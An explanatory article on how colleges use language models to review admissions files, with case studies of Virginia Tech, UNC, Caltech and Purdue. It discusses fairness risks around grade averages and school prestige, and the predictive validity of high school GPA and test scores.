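# Language models in college admissions review: fairness risks and the use of grades and school prestige

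## How selective colleges choose, and what a language model can be asked to do

In selective admission, a college has more qualified applicants than places and must decide whom to admit. Most colleges in the United States do not face this problem. Klasik (2025), in *College Admissions*, found that the colleges in the three most competitive categories of Barron's, a standard guide, make up 21% of all colleges and enrol 11% of all students. Staff at selective colleges usually read and rate each application. Some admissions offices have begun to give part of that reading to large language models (LLMs), which are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and follow written instructions, in this case to summarise, score or judge an application.

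Much of the concern about fairness centres on the applicant's grades and the name of the school that awarded them. Both help indicate how ready a student is for college, but they also tend to correlate with family advantage.

### The application file

Carla Jensen is an invented applicant from Tarrow Creek High School, an invented rural public school. Her transcript lists her courses, grades and two averages. Her grade point average (GPA), the mean of her course grades, is 3.8 on the usual 4-point scale. Her "weighted" average is 4.1 because Tarrow Creek adds points for advanced courses. Her counsellor attaches a school profile, a one- or two-page description of the school's courses, grading rules and results. According to the profile, Tarrow Creek offers four Advanced Placement (AP) courses, which are college-level classes with national exams, and its students average 1080 on the SAT admission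 test. Carla took three of the AP courses and scored 1310 on the SAT. She also sends essays, a list of activities and letters of recommendation.

Colleges treat each of these items as a signal, an observable fact that helps them estimate something they cannot observe, such as readiness for college. Grades count most. In *Factors in the Admission Decision*, a survey by the National Association for College Admission Counseling (NACAC), 77% of 185 four-year colleges gave "considerable importance" to grades in college-preparatory courses for fall 2023 entry, and 64% gave it to the strength of the curriculum. Only 19% gave it to the essay, 11% to teacher recommendations and 5% to admission tests. The figure for tests was 46% in 2018, before many colleges made them optional. The survey is not limited to selective colleges, so it may understate the weight of essays and letters at colleges where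 nearly every serious applicant has high grades.

The high school itself is not on the survey's list of factors, but it affects how a reader interprets most of them. School tier means any ranking of the school or college an applicant attended, by prestige, selectivity or the past results of its students. A reader may trust a 3.8 from a famous school more than a 3.8 from one that nobody in the office has heard of. A profile from the school can supply some of the missing background. The College Board's *Creating Your School Profile* advises schools to explain any weighting of grades, list AP and honours courses, and report the range of test scores. The Common App's *Developing a school profile* (2025) reports that more than 70% of applications made through its widely used shared form include a profile, and that those without one come more often from small, charter, new or rural schools.

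The file also contains clues to her family's socioeconomic status (SES), which is its social position as measured by income, education and occupation. Even if a form leaves out family income, other entries can act as a proxy, meaning permitted information that stands in for what was left out. A postcode can be a proxy, as can a fee waiver, which lets low-income students apply without paying, or first-generation status, which means that neither parent completed a college degree (exact definitions vary).

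### From first reader to committee

The First Circuit's *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2020), an appeals court ruling in a lawsuit over race in Harvard's admissions, gives an unusually detailed public account of what happens next. The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) reversed that ruling and struck down the race-conscious part of the process. The rest of the account describes Harvard's practice for students entering in the mid-2010s, and details have changed since.

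Harvard's admissions officers, about 40 in all, divided the applications by region, and one "first reader" took all the applications from a given high school. That reader gave each applicant six ratings, with 1 the best: academic, extracurricular, athletic, school support (the strength of the recommendations), personal and overall. The guidelines linked an academic 2 to top grades and SAT section scores in the mid-to-high 700s, and a 3 to section scores between the mid-600s and low 700s. Carla's 1310 averages 655 a section, which suggests a 3. But readers did not use a formula for any of the ratings, and the overall rating was not a weighted sum of the other five.

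A regional subcommittee then met for three to five days and made recommendations to the full committee of forty. The full committee discussed candidates one by one and required a majority vote to admit. It typically admitted more than 2,000 candidates tentatively for a class of about 1,600, so it went back over the list and removed some, a step Harvard called the "lop".

The University of North Carolina left more to the first reader. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, it received about 43,500 applications in a typical year for a class of 4,200, and about forty readers each reviewed roughly five applications an hour. They rated academics, activities, personal qualities and the essay, then recommended a decision, which usually stood. A committee of experienced staff checked every recommendation using a report that included the applicant's GPA, class rank, test scores and ratings.

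Grades can matter most before a committee meets. *Reading an Application*, an episode of the podcast Admissions Beat about choosing the class of 2029, describes how this works at Dartmouth. At least two officers review a file before it reaches committee, starting with the courses the student's high school offers, the courses the student chose and the grades that followed. Everyone on the committee's list has already passed this academic screen, so discussion turns to what the student would bring to the college. Jacques Steinberg, a journalist who sat in for about eight hours, rarely heard anyone discuss test scores. When officers do consider a score, they compare it with the norm at the applicant's school. The dean, Lee Coffin, said, for example, that a 1350 is a great score from a school where 1100 is normal. Carla's 1310 looks much stronger by that comparison than on Harvard's written scale.

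In graduate admission, the GPA is a college average and the "school" is the applicant's undergraduate college. Professors in the department often choose whom to admit, and they may know the applicant's college by reputation or through colleagues who teach there.

### What colleges mean by holistic review

Nearly all selective colleges say they use holistic review, which means judging an applicant on the whole file (grades, courses, essays, activities, circumstances) and not by a formula alone. Admissions officers interpret the term differently. In *What are We Talking About When We Talk About Holistic Review?*, Bastedo, Bowman and colleagues (2018) asked 311 admissions officers at 174 selective colleges what it meant to them. Half described reading every part of the file, 19% described getting to know the applicant as a person, beyond grades and scores, and 29% described judging achievements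 against the opportunities available in the applicant's family and school. This last view was most common at the most selective colleges, where 47% of officers held it. Eight officers at one large public university split evenly between reading the whole file and reading it in context.

The same officers judged three simulated applicants, one of whom had good grades and had taken the hardest courses available at a poorer high school. Among officers who received detailed information about the high schools, those who defined holistic review in terms of context were more likely than the others to admit him. The sample came from people attending one conference, and 31% of those invited took part, so the exact shares may not hold across the profession.

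Telling a language model to "review this application holistically" does not specify which of these practices the college wants. The output will resemble one of them more than the others, though nobody in the admissions office chose that practice.

### How a language model produces a score

Staff give an LLM a text prompt that combines the applicant's documents with an instruction, usually a rubric (a list of criteria with a description of each score level). Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If the instruction calls for a score from 0 to 3, the model produces the score as a token in the same way. Many systems select among the likely tokens partly at random, so the same file can receive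 different scores on different runs. Many newer models also write out reasoning before the score, which influences it. Unless staff specify weights, no table assigns, say, 35% to grades and 10% to awards. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings that were adjusted during training to fit human writing, which includes a lot about which schools are prestigious and how promising students describe themselves.

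Small changes to a prompt can have large effects on a model's admissions decisions. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) gave synthetic applicant profiles to four small open models and asked for a one-word decision, "admit" or "reject". For colleges that accept between 30% and 50% of applicants, Google's Gemma 2 admitted 74.2% when the prompt included only that range, but 33.3% when it included the college's exact acceptance rate instead. Meta's Llama 3.1 rejected nearly everyone in the one-word format but admitted applicants at plausible rates when the researchers required a short justification. These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

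The choice of model also affects scores, especially for weaker essays. In *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*, Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026) scored about 1,200 statements of purpose with three OpenAI models, using the same 18-point rubric. When GPT-5.2, the newest of the three, gave a statement 13 or more, the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by about 2 points or less on average. When it gave a statement less than 10, they differed by 4 points or more on average. One of the models, GPT-5-mini, was inadequate for the task and may account for some of the disagreement. Still, a college that changes models between admission cycles could change its standard for weaker essays without changing its rubric.

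### Extracting, scoring, ranking and recommending

A college said to "use AI in admissions" may be using it to extract facts, score one component of an application, rank applicants or recommend a decision. GPA and the name of the applicant's school play a different role in each task, as Carla's file shows.

Extraction means copying facts from documents into a database, such as Carla's courses, grades and GPA. The task has a right answer, which staff can check against the transcript. The obvious hazard is mixing weighted and unweighted GPAs. If the model records Carla's weighted 4.1 and the next applicant's unweighted 3.9, every later comparison of the two will be wrong. The school's name should serve only to identify the record. But if staff also want all grades converted to a common scale and Carla's school profile is missing, the model may fill the gap with an assumption about rural public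 schools, and the result will look like any other extracted number.

Scoring one component requires judgement. Aggarwal and colleagues had a language model score statements from applicants to a summer research programme for undergraduates at Purdue University, although this was not college admission. Their rubric covered motivation, initiative, understanding of the programme, career direction, reflection and problem solving, each on a scale from 0 to 3. The model had to support every score with excerpts from the statement. GPA was not in the rubric, but a minimum GPA of 3.2 was one of several conditions that had already reduced about 3,000 applications to 1,200 before scoring.

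The applicant's college also affected the scores, though less visibly. In 2024, when people did the scoring, the rubric measured initiative against what a student's own college offered, so a self-driven project with one professor at a small liberal arts college could earn the top mark. The 2026 rubric reserved the top mark for students who sought opportunities outside their home institution. That rule is easier for a model to apply consistently, but it no longer makes allowance for students whose colleges have little research of their own.

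Something similar could happen to Carla if a college asked a model to score only her essay. Suppose she writes that she kept straight As while working evenings, and that Tarrow Creek has had no physics teacher for two years. The prompt would then contain information about her grades and her school, even if staff withheld her transcript and didn't ask the model to consider either. If staff deleted the school's name, the essay would still show that her school had no physics teacher.

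Ranking places applicants in order, either by adding up component scores or by comparing files directly. At Purdue, the programme coordinator made every selection, but the model's scores set the reading order. The coordinator started with the highest total, compared the cited evidence with the scores, and finished in about four hours. In a direct comparison, the school's name can matter more. If Carla is compared with an applicant from a well-known private school who has the same 3.8 average, their averages can't determine the order, and the model could easily use the school's name instead. Without a school profile, the model's input also doesn't show that three AP courses were nearly everything Carla's school offered.

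A recommended decision combines all of this in one answer. Nghiem and colleagues tested this kind of request by prompting the model to act as a member of a named college's admissions committee. They gave it GPA, SAT score, activities, type of high school, postcode, fee-waiver eligibility and first-generation status, but no instruction on how to weigh them. If a college did the same with Carla's full file, the model would have both her GPA and her school, and staff could not tell from a bare "reject" how either had affected the decision. They could ask for reasons, but the model would generate the explanation by the same process, and it might not match what produced the decision.

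### Models trained on past decisions

Colleges used formulas and statistical models long before LLMs. The simplest are fixed rules, such as a minimum GPA. Others learn from a college's own records. Georgia Tech, according to an article from USC, the University of Southern California, has experimented with machine learning to replicate its admissions decisions. One common method, logistic regression, estimates the probability *p* that the college would admit an applicant:

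log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × GPA + *b*₂ × test score + *b*₃ × child of a graduate + …

The computer calculates the weights, the *b*'s, that best fit past decisions. Harvard's research office built models of this type to study admissions decisions, not to make them. According to the First Circuit, the office used applications for the classes of 2009 to 2016 and found that low-income applicants received an advantage, but a smaller one than athletes or the children of graduates did.

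A model like this reproduces the habits of the committee it learned from, including any preference for certain high schools. But analysts can inspect its weights, and it uses only the columns they supply. If they leave out the school's name, the name can affect the result only through columns that act as proxies for it.

An off-the-shelf LLM has usually not been trained on the college's decisions. Its tendencies come from general text and its developer's later training, and they may differ from anything the college's committee has done. It can draw on any phrase in the file, and the college has no short list of weights to inspect. Nghiem and colleagues estimated such weights from outside by running 4.8 million one-word prompts and fitting a regression to the answers.

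The two approaches can overlap. Purdue's staff calibrated their model with about three human-scored statements at each of three performance levels, which brought some of the programme's own judgement into the prompt. A college could go further and train an LLM on years of its past decisions. The college would then have to check the model for the committee's old preferences as well as those the model learned from general text.

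## Why admissions offices are adopting language models

The most common reason admissions offices adopt language models is the number of applications they receive. The University of Michigan received a record 115,125 undergraduate applications for fall 2026, up 29% in five years, according to ClickOnDetroit's *University of Michigan sets new record for fall 2026 undergraduate applications* (2026). Applications to the University of Virginia rose 27% in one year to 82,118, according to UVA Magazine's *Applications make history again* (2026). Chalkbeat's *How researchers see AI helping university admissions officers comb through college essays* (2023) reports that Melissa Clinedinst, NACAC's research director, could see AI's appeal to officials with tens of thousands of essays and limited staff. Tight budgets add to the pressure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help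 Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026).

Supporters also expect earlier decisions and steadier scoring. Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, told the Associated Press that "humans get tired; some days are better than others," but "the AI is consistent" (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*).

A college with many applicants can still choose not to use AI. Michigan had more than 105,000 applicants in the 2023–24 cycle, and one of its admissions counsellors confirmed that the office used no AI in review, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025). The University of Southern California tells applicants in *Humanizing the Admission Process* that it uses no AI to calculate GPAs or summarise files. Other colleges have reduced the amount their staff have to read. Georgia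 Tech and the University of Georgia dropped their additional essays in 2026, according to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia Tech joins UGA in dropping additional application essays* (2026), although Georgia Tech said its aim was to simplify applying.

Some of the growth in applications comes from colleges' own choices. Virginia Tech joined the Common App in 2020, began accepting self-reported academic records and simplified its fee waivers. Its first-year applications rose more than 50% between 2018 and 2024, according to Virginia Tech's *Record high* (2024).

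### Virginia Tech's essay reader

Virginia Tech (2025) reported 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025, 10.2% more than a year earlier, for a class of 7,085. For the next cycle, which opened in August 2025, the university replaced one of its two human essay readers with a language model. Espinoza described the process in a Forbes interview that COWC reposted.

If Carla applied, she would answer four questions in no more than 120 words each. Staff would remove her identifying details, so readers would see only the questions and her answers. One trained person would score each answer on a 12-point scale, using criteria tied to the university's mission. Three language models would also score it, and their majority vote would set the AI score. If the two scores differed by more than two points, such as a 9 from the person and a 6 from the models, a second person would read the answer. Admissions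 staff would then make the decision, and Espinoza says grades, course rigour and the applicant's choice of major carry the most weight.

This task is scoring one component, the second of the four described earlier. The models receive information about Carla's grades and school only if she mentions it, for example by writing about going two years without a physics teacher.

Under Virginia Tech's old system, two people scored every essay, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. The new system compares a person's score with a program's and lowers the threshold to two points. Virginia Tech presents the lower threshold as a safeguard. It catches smaller disagreements, but two scores that are close may still both be wrong.

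Public accounts of the AI score also differ. The university's announcement refers to a single large language model that its researchers trained. Espinoza told Forbes that they had moved away from a "supervised" model and had found the three-model vote more reliable. "Supervised" normally means trained to reproduce past human scores. But he also said the AI had been trained on the last few admission cycles. This matters because a model trained on old scores learns the scoring habits of the people who gave them.

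Espinoza told Gecker that the system saves "at least 8,000 hours", based on an average of two minutes per essay. The arithmetic is close:

57,622 applicants × 4 essays × 2 minutes = 460,976 minutes, or about 7,683 hours

Rounding up to 250,000 essays gives 8,333 hours. In the Forbes interview, Espinoza cited nearly 500,000 essays and 16,000 hours, counting each essay twice because two people used to read it.

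The estimate leaves out the extra readings that disagreements cause. Let *g* be the share of essays that went to a third reader under the old system, and *f* the share that go to a second human now. Human readings per essay have fallen from 2 + *g* to 1 + *f*, so

hours saved = 7,683 × (1 + *g* − *f*)

Virginia Tech's announcement doesn't give the share of essays sent to another reader under the old rule or the new one. If the share rose from 5% to 20%, the saving is about 6,500 hours. Most of the saved time was volunteers' time, so the admissions office doesn't save four salaries. Espinoza said that 200 to 300 faculty and staff members usually served as second readers, so each gets back roughly 26 to 38 hours, or about a week of work.

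The university expected to send decisions in late January, about a month sooner than usual. It had also moved its early application deadline from 15 November to 1 November, which could account for up to two weeks of the difference.

There is less evidence on accuracy. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* say that a team led by Louis Hickman, a psychologist who studies technology at work, tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but give no results. Espinoza promised research papers, and he presented the system as a case study at an April 2026 conference for admissions officers and registrars, according to the programme entry (Espinoza and Pacheco, 2026, in *Admissions in the Age of AI*). Hickman also co-wrote *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (2023), which found that applicants whose short essays showed leadership were slightly more likely to graduate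 within six years, even after the researchers accounted for test scores and demographics. The study supports the idea that software can find useful information in essays, but it did not test the system Virginia Tech now uses. A proper check of that system would report how often the AI and human scores agree, how often two humans agree on the same essays, and whether either rate differs between groups of applicants.

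### UNC-Chapel Hill, Caltech and Purdue

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) began scoring essays by computer in 2019, using Project Essay Grade, an older kind of program than an LLM, made by Measurement Incorporated. The program compares features of an essay, such as vocabulary, grammar, sentence variety and length, with those of essays that people have already graded, and predicts the score a person would give, from 1 to 4. The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025) cites the company's explanation that the engine does not read as a human grader would.

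Rachelle Feldman, UNC's vice provost for enrolment, said the admissions office used AI to review writing because it wanted more consistent scores and wanted its evaluators to concentrate on content, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). Evaluators can override the AI's scores. UNC budgeted up to $53,000 for the service in 2024–25, or about 72 cents for each of the 73,192 applications it had received the year before, a count given in UNC-Chapel Hill's *Carolina welcomes 5,624 new students this fall* (2024).

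Most applicants learned of the scoring only in January 2025, when the student newspaper published details from the office's guidelines for readers. UNC's media office told the paper that no law required the university to read essays, but that staff read every one. Gecker reported "a barrage of negative feedback" from applicants, parents and students. The Daily Tar Heel's editorial *The admissions process is compromised by AI and the Board of Trustees* (2025) blamed a different product, Reader AI, a summarising tool that comes with the office's application software.

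The same documents help show how a score with little weight in most files could still decide a borderline one. Feldman said that no decision would ever rest on the score alone. But in January 2023, to meet its targets, the office needed to move 700 North Carolina residents out of its provisional admit group and make other changes. Staff presentations listed the automated essay scores, along with activities and personal qualities, among the factors readers should consider when they reversed decisions.

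After the criticism, UNC updated its admissions website to say that AI programs provide "data points" about both essays and transcripts. Shimabukuro (2026), an article written with AI assistance, quotes the page as listing "the rigor of students' coursework" among the things AI looks at. Counting Carla's AP courses would be extraction, but rating the rigor of her coursework would be scoring. A fair rating would have to consider that Tarrow Creek offers only four AP courses.

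Caltech uses an AI tool called VIVA to check whether applicants understand research they submit as their own. A student uploads a paper and answers questions that the software generates from it, according to *Viva VIVA!*, a post by the tool's maker, InitialView. *How AI is being used in the college admission process* (Kaleem and Gecker, 2026) reports that an AI voice asks the questions on video, that faculty and admissions officers review the recording, and that Caltech used the tool for roughly 10% of recent early applicants. VIVA does not fit neatly into any of the four tasks because it produces new evidence, which people then judge.

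Caltech is more concerned with authenticity than speed. InitialView argues that chatbots and paid research programmes have made written work less trustworthy. The interview may well expose a student who can't explain a paper, but students choose whether to send Caltech the recording, and InitialView says that most of those who struggle don't. A missing interview may therefore mean that the student did badly, never tried, or was put off by the $22 fee. Caltech's *Research Papers and Publications* recommends the interview without requiring it, and refers students who can't afford it to InitialView for a waiver. The page also defines research as work with a laboratory at a university or similar organisation, and about 42% of a recent admitted class submitted some. Carla is unlikely to have a laboratory nearby, though she could send other projects as a portfolio.

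The clearest case of ranking is Purdue's summer research programme, where the model's scores set the coordinator's reading order. Aggarwal and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 scored the roughly 1,200 statements in about 4.6 hours for $25, or two cents each. Recruiting and training human graders and reconciling their scores had taken weeks.

The coordinator's four-hour review averaged 12 seconds per applicant. The statements were about 500 to 2,000 words long, and at 250 words a minute even the shortest takes about two minutes to read. The coordinator could check the excerpts that the model cited but could not have read every statement in full, so the chances of a student near the bottom of the list depended heavily on the model's score.

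The lowest scores were also the least stable. GPT-4o was more lenient or erratic with weak statements than GPT-5.2, and the team had to revisit its calibration examples whenever the model changed. The team compared the model's scores with human scores only informally.

Many other uses extract or summarise information. Georgia Tech told Gecker that it was introducing a tool to read transfer students' transcripts, which staff had previously typed into a database course by course, and hoped to extend it to high school transcripts. Stony Brook University was testing summaries of essays and letters that would point out, for example, a parent's death or an illness behind a bad year. North Carolina State University uses AI to summarise key data from the application and transcript before a person reads the file, according to *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges* (Holman, 2025). A summary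 can draw attention to hardship that a tired reader would miss, but if the summary omits it, a reader in a hurry may never learn of it.

Medical schools offer an example closer to automated selection. At the Zucker School of Medicine in New York, an AI system does the first screening of about 5,000 applications, according to *AI will now read your medical school application*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC).

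### How many colleges use AI in review

Few colleges used AI to review applications in the 2024–25 admissions cycle. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a College Board survey of admissions leaders conducted in July 2025. In that survey, 5% of colleges used AI to sort and process applications for review, 3% used it for qualitative analysis of written materials, and 1% used it for automated scoring. Another 16% were considering automated scoring. Chatbots were much more common, at 33%.

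The College Board sent the survey to about 2,800 institutions and heard from 345, or roughly 12%. Fewer than 280 answered the questions about AI, so the 1% figure represents about three colleges. The survey also came before Virginia Tech's launch, and current use is probably higher, though the survey can't show by how much. Espinoza told Gecker that several colleges were interested and waiting to see how people reacted to Virginia Tech.

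Much larger figures circulate, but they are poor evidence about application review. The Mix (2025), a student publication, repeats a 2023 finding by the firm Intelligent that 50% of admissions officers use AI. "Using AI" could mean running a chatbot or drafting emails, and the gap between 33% and 1% in the College Board survey shows how much that distinction matters. EdScoop reported that just over half of 160 admissions leaders in four countries, polled by Acuity Insights, believed AI would transform the evaluation of applicants. Acuity sells admissions assessments, so the poll concerned its own market, and a prediction doesn't measure what colleges do now.

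### Does consistent scoring make admissions fairer?

Supporters often treat consistency and fairness as nearly the same thing. They argue, roughly, that people score unevenly for reasons unrelated to the applicant, which is unfair, and that a machine is fairer because it does not do this.

Human readers probably score unevenly. Aggarwal and colleagues cite research in which human grading varied with fatigue and the time of day. Ava Butzu, a former admissions counsellor at Michigan, told The Daily Tar Heel that reading applications 40 hours a week from November to February was sometimes "a drudge". Virginia Tech's old rule allowed two readers to differ by four points out of 12 before anyone else looked at the essay.

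Some automated systems score more consistently than others. A fixed scoring engine like UNC's should give an unchanged essay the same score every time, and Feldman said that its scores were generally more consistent than those of human graders. A language model can score the same essay differently from run to run, and its standard can shift when the college changes models. A majority vote among three models reduces this variation only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each model scores 20% of good essays too low. If their errors are independent, the vote will score about 10% of good essays too low (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). If all three undervalue the same essays, the vote will score 20% too low, the same share as one model alone.

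The step from consistency to fairness is the weakest part of the argument. A score can be wrong in two ways: it can scatter at random around the right value, or it can be off in the same direction every time. Statisticians call the steady error bias, and

average squared error = bias² + variance

where variance measures the scatter. Suppose human readers score essays about evening jobs correctly on average, but with a typical scatter of two points either way. A model has no scatter, but takes two points off every such essay. The average squared error is 4 in both cases. With the human readers, some applicants like Carla gain and others lose. With the model, all of them lose. If the human reader shares the model's dislike of such essays, the two scores will agree and Virginia Tech's two-point rule will not send the essay to anyone else.

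Human readers have biases too, and a model's could turn out to be smaller, but that has to be measured and can't be inferred from the model's consistency. Training can also spread a few people's preferences. UNC trained its engine on scores from its "strongest evaluators", so any preference they share, perhaps for long sentences, now affects every applicant's score, even if they didn't read the application. Purdue's 2026 rubric replaced subjective descriptions with observable behaviours, which made the model's scoring more consistent, but it also dropped the earlier allowance for what a student's own college offered.

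Consistency has one clear advantage for fairness because steady errors are easier to find and correct. Staff can give a model hundreds of essays that differ in one detail, see whether the scores change, and fix the problem for every applicant at once. They could hardly do the same with 200 volunteers. But a college gains this advantage only if it runs the tests. Purdue's team scored 1,200 students with a model and left a formal fairness audit for later.

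## What a grade average measures and how well it predicts college results

A college can find consistent errors in a score only by comparing the score with something else. Academic ratings are usually compared with students' first-year college grades, whether they return for a second year, and whether they graduate. Researchers have often compared high school GPA, the signal colleges weight most heavily, with these outcomes. Some found a strong relationship and others a very weak one, largely because they studied different students and tried to predict different outcomes.

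### What goes into a grade average

A GPA averages grades from several years of courses. Suppose Carla has taken 20 year-long courses and earned 16 As (4 points each) and 4 Bs (3 points each):

(16 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 20 = 76 / 20 = 3.8

If her school adds a point for each of six advanced courses, three AP and three honours, her weighted average is 82 / 20 = 4.1. A student with identical grades at a school that offers many AP courses might take twelve and have a weighted average of 4.4. Most of that gap would come from the difference in the courses the two schools offer.

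A grade also reflects effort and organisation along with knowledge, because teachers usually count homework, deadlines and class participation as well as tests. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, suggest that grades partly capture attendance too, whereas a test score measures only how a student did on the day. This mixture can help grades predict college results, because college students also have to attend class and finish their work. But it makes a GPA harder to interpret, because a B in algebra may mean that a student knows most of the algebra, or knows all of it and rarely hands in homework.

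Teachers also grade by different standards. One may give an A to the best tenth of the class and another to everyone who completes the work. A 3.8 could put Carla near the top of her class at Tarrow Creek but in the middle at a school with generous grading. Many colleges try to allow for this. At the University of California, San Diego, readers see several versions of each applicant's GPA and how each compares with those of other applicants from the same high school, according to the university's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025).

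The same workgroup of faculty and administrators tested whether California high schools all grade to one standard. It compared the transcripts of students who entered mathematics-heavy majors in 2023 and 2024 with their results on the university's mathematics placement exam. It rejected the idea of a common standard at odds of less than 1 in 10,000. But the test can't separate generous grading from weak teaching. Students with As in algebra may do badly on the exam because their teacher marked leniently, or because the school had no qualified teacher and covered half the material.

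### Grade inflation

Grade inflation is a rise in grades without a matching rise in learning. Even if every school raised its grades by the same amount, colleges couldn't fully adjust by expecting higher averages, because an unweighted GPA can't go above 4.0. For example, five students might once have earned averages of 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0. If their teachers grade 0.4 points more generously, the same work earns 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.0, and a college can no longer tell the top three apart by GPA.

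A task force of the UC Academic Senate (2020), the faculty body of the University of California (UC), found that even before the pandemic, grading standards varied greatly among California high schools and grade inflation had pushed applicants' averages closer together. During the pandemic, many classes switched to pass/fail grades and teachers often felt they had to lower their standards, according to the San Diego workgroup.

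The workgroup also compared the high school math grades of students whom the university had placed at the same level. Between 2020 and 2023, the average grade rose at almost every level. Better learning doesn't easily explain this, since students at a given level had roughly the same skills. Grade inflation is one likely cause, but UC also stopped considering test scores during this period and relied more on grades, so it may have admitted students with higher grades at every skill level.

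### Predictive validity and range restriction

Predictive validity is how closely a signal recorded at admission tracks a later outcome. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when the signal has no linear relationship with the outcome and 1 when it predicts the outcome perfectly. The square of *r* is the share of variance in the outcome that the signal explains, so a signal with a correlation of 0.30 explains 9% of the variance.

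The UC task force calls a correlation above 0.5 high for research on human behaviour, and one that explains 10% to 25% of the variance moderate. A moderate correlation can still go with large differences in outcomes. For example, SAT scores explained 21% of the variance in first-year grades among UC students. Of the students with scores below 700, 35% left after one year, compared with 3% of those with scores above 1400.

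Researchers can calculate these correlations only for students who enrolled, because rejected applicants never receive grades from the college. Enrolled students also have similar high school grades, which shrinks the correlation, an effect statisticians call range restriction. For example, a college that admits almost nobody with a GPA below 3.7 has few low averages to compare with the high ones.

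They can estimate what the correlation would be among all applicants. Let *u* be the applicants' spread in GPA divided by the admitted students' spread, with both measured as standard deviations. Assume that an extra point of GPA predicts the same gain in college grades in both groups, and that actual grades scatter equally widely around the prediction. A wider spread in GPA then increases the explained variance by a factor of *u*² and leaves the unexplained variance alone. If *r*′ is the correlation among all applicants,

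*r*′² / (1 − *r*′²) = *u*² × *r*² / (1 − *r*²)

Solving for *r*′ gives the standard correction:

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

With *r* = 0.30 and *u* = 1.5, the top of the fraction is 0.45 and the bottom is √1.1125, or about 1.055, so *r*′ is about 0.43. The share of variance explained doubles, from 9% to 18%.

Holistic review can make this correction too small. A selective college that admits someone with a 3.3 usually has a reason, such as a remarkable science project, and that student may do well in college for the same reason. A 3.3 therefore seems to predict better results than it would for a typical applicant. *UC Regents Should Consider All Evidence and Options* (Kurlaender, Reber and Rothstein, 2020) argued that this had happened at UC, and that UC's data understated the value of grades in particular because UC gave them more weight than test scores.

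Range restriction and grade inflation can both lower the measured correlation between grades and college results. If range restriction is the cause, grades may still be useful for choosing among applicants, even though they are a poor guide to differences among those admitted. Inflation, however, bunches together the grades of the applicants themselves, and no formula can recover the lost differences.

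### Chicago graduates and Ivy-Plus students

The best-known evidence that grades predict college graduation comes from Allensworth and Clark (2020), who studied students from Chicago's public high schools. The sample included 55,084 students who finished high school between 2006 and 2009 and went straight to a four-year college, according to Inside Higher Ed. High school GPA was five times as strong a predictor of college graduation as ACT scores, according to the American Educational Research Association's *Research Finds that High School GPAs Are Stronger Predictors of College Graduation* (2020). GPA predicted graduation consistently across high schools, while how well ACT scores predicted it depended on which high school the student had attended.

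Allensworth and Clark found that students with the same GPA graduated from college at very different rates depending on their high school, although these differences were smaller than the effect of GPA. UChicago News' *Test scores don’t stack up to GPAs in predicting college success* lists possible reasons: more rigorous courses, better non-academic support, or families with more resources choosing certain schools. ACT (2020), which makes the ACT test, replied that the results showed its scores to be a more consistent indicator of academic preparation than GPA. ACT has a commercial interest in that interpretation, and the study measured graduation, which depends on more than preparation.

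Friedman and colleagues found almost the opposite at Ivy-Plus colleges (the eight Ivy League colleges plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). They used records from several of these colleges, covering 14,620 students who entered between 2017 and 2023, to predict first-year college GPA. High school GPA alone explained 4.7% of the variance, and test scores alone explained 18.6%. Together they explained 18.9%, so high school GPA added very little beyond test scores.

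After the researchers adjusted for family income, race, gender, the type of high school and several other characteristics, a high school GPA one point higher predicted a first-year GPA about 0.10 higher, as did an SAT score 100 points higher. By these estimates, Carla's predicted first-year GPA would be 0.02 lower with a 3.8 than with a 4.0, and 0.21 lower with a 1310 than with a 1510. The standard deviation of first-year GPA was 0.47, so a 3.8 and a 4.0 predicted nearly the same first-year grades for these students.

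Uneven grading standards probably explain part of this weakness. When Friedman and colleagues compared students from the same high school, the gain for each point of GPA rose from 0.10 to 0.15, though test scores still predicted more. But Jesse Rothstein, one of the three critics of UC's review, found in 1993 UC admissions data that grades predicted college success as well across high schools as within them. Uneven standards may weaken prediction more now than they did in 1993, or they may weaken it more at the most selective colleges.

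### The University of California's testing review

UC's results fall between those from Chicago and those from the Ivy-Plus colleges. The 2020 task force analysed the first-year grades of 90,504 students from the 2010 to 2012 admission cycles. The table shows how much of the variance in those grades each signal explained.

| Students | High school GPA alone | SAT alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16% | 21% | 26% |
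| Family income under $30,000 | 12% | 17% | 22% |
| Family income of $120,000 or more | 17% | 12% | 20% |
| First-generation | 12% | 16% | 21% |
| Not first-generation | 15% | 14% | 21% |

In every group, grades and test scores together predicted college results better than either alone. Scores were the stronger single predictor for low-income students, while grades were stronger for high-income students. So a college that drops test scores loses the stronger single predictor for low-income applicants, whom it often hopes to help by making that change.

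Rothstein disputed this reading. Students from advantaged families tend to score higher on the SAT and do better in college, for reasons that include money, schooling and how well college suits them. A test that measures advantage will therefore predict college grades even if it adds little information about how students from similar families differ. Rothstein wrote that this allows the SAT to "launder" information about family background that a college could not openly use.

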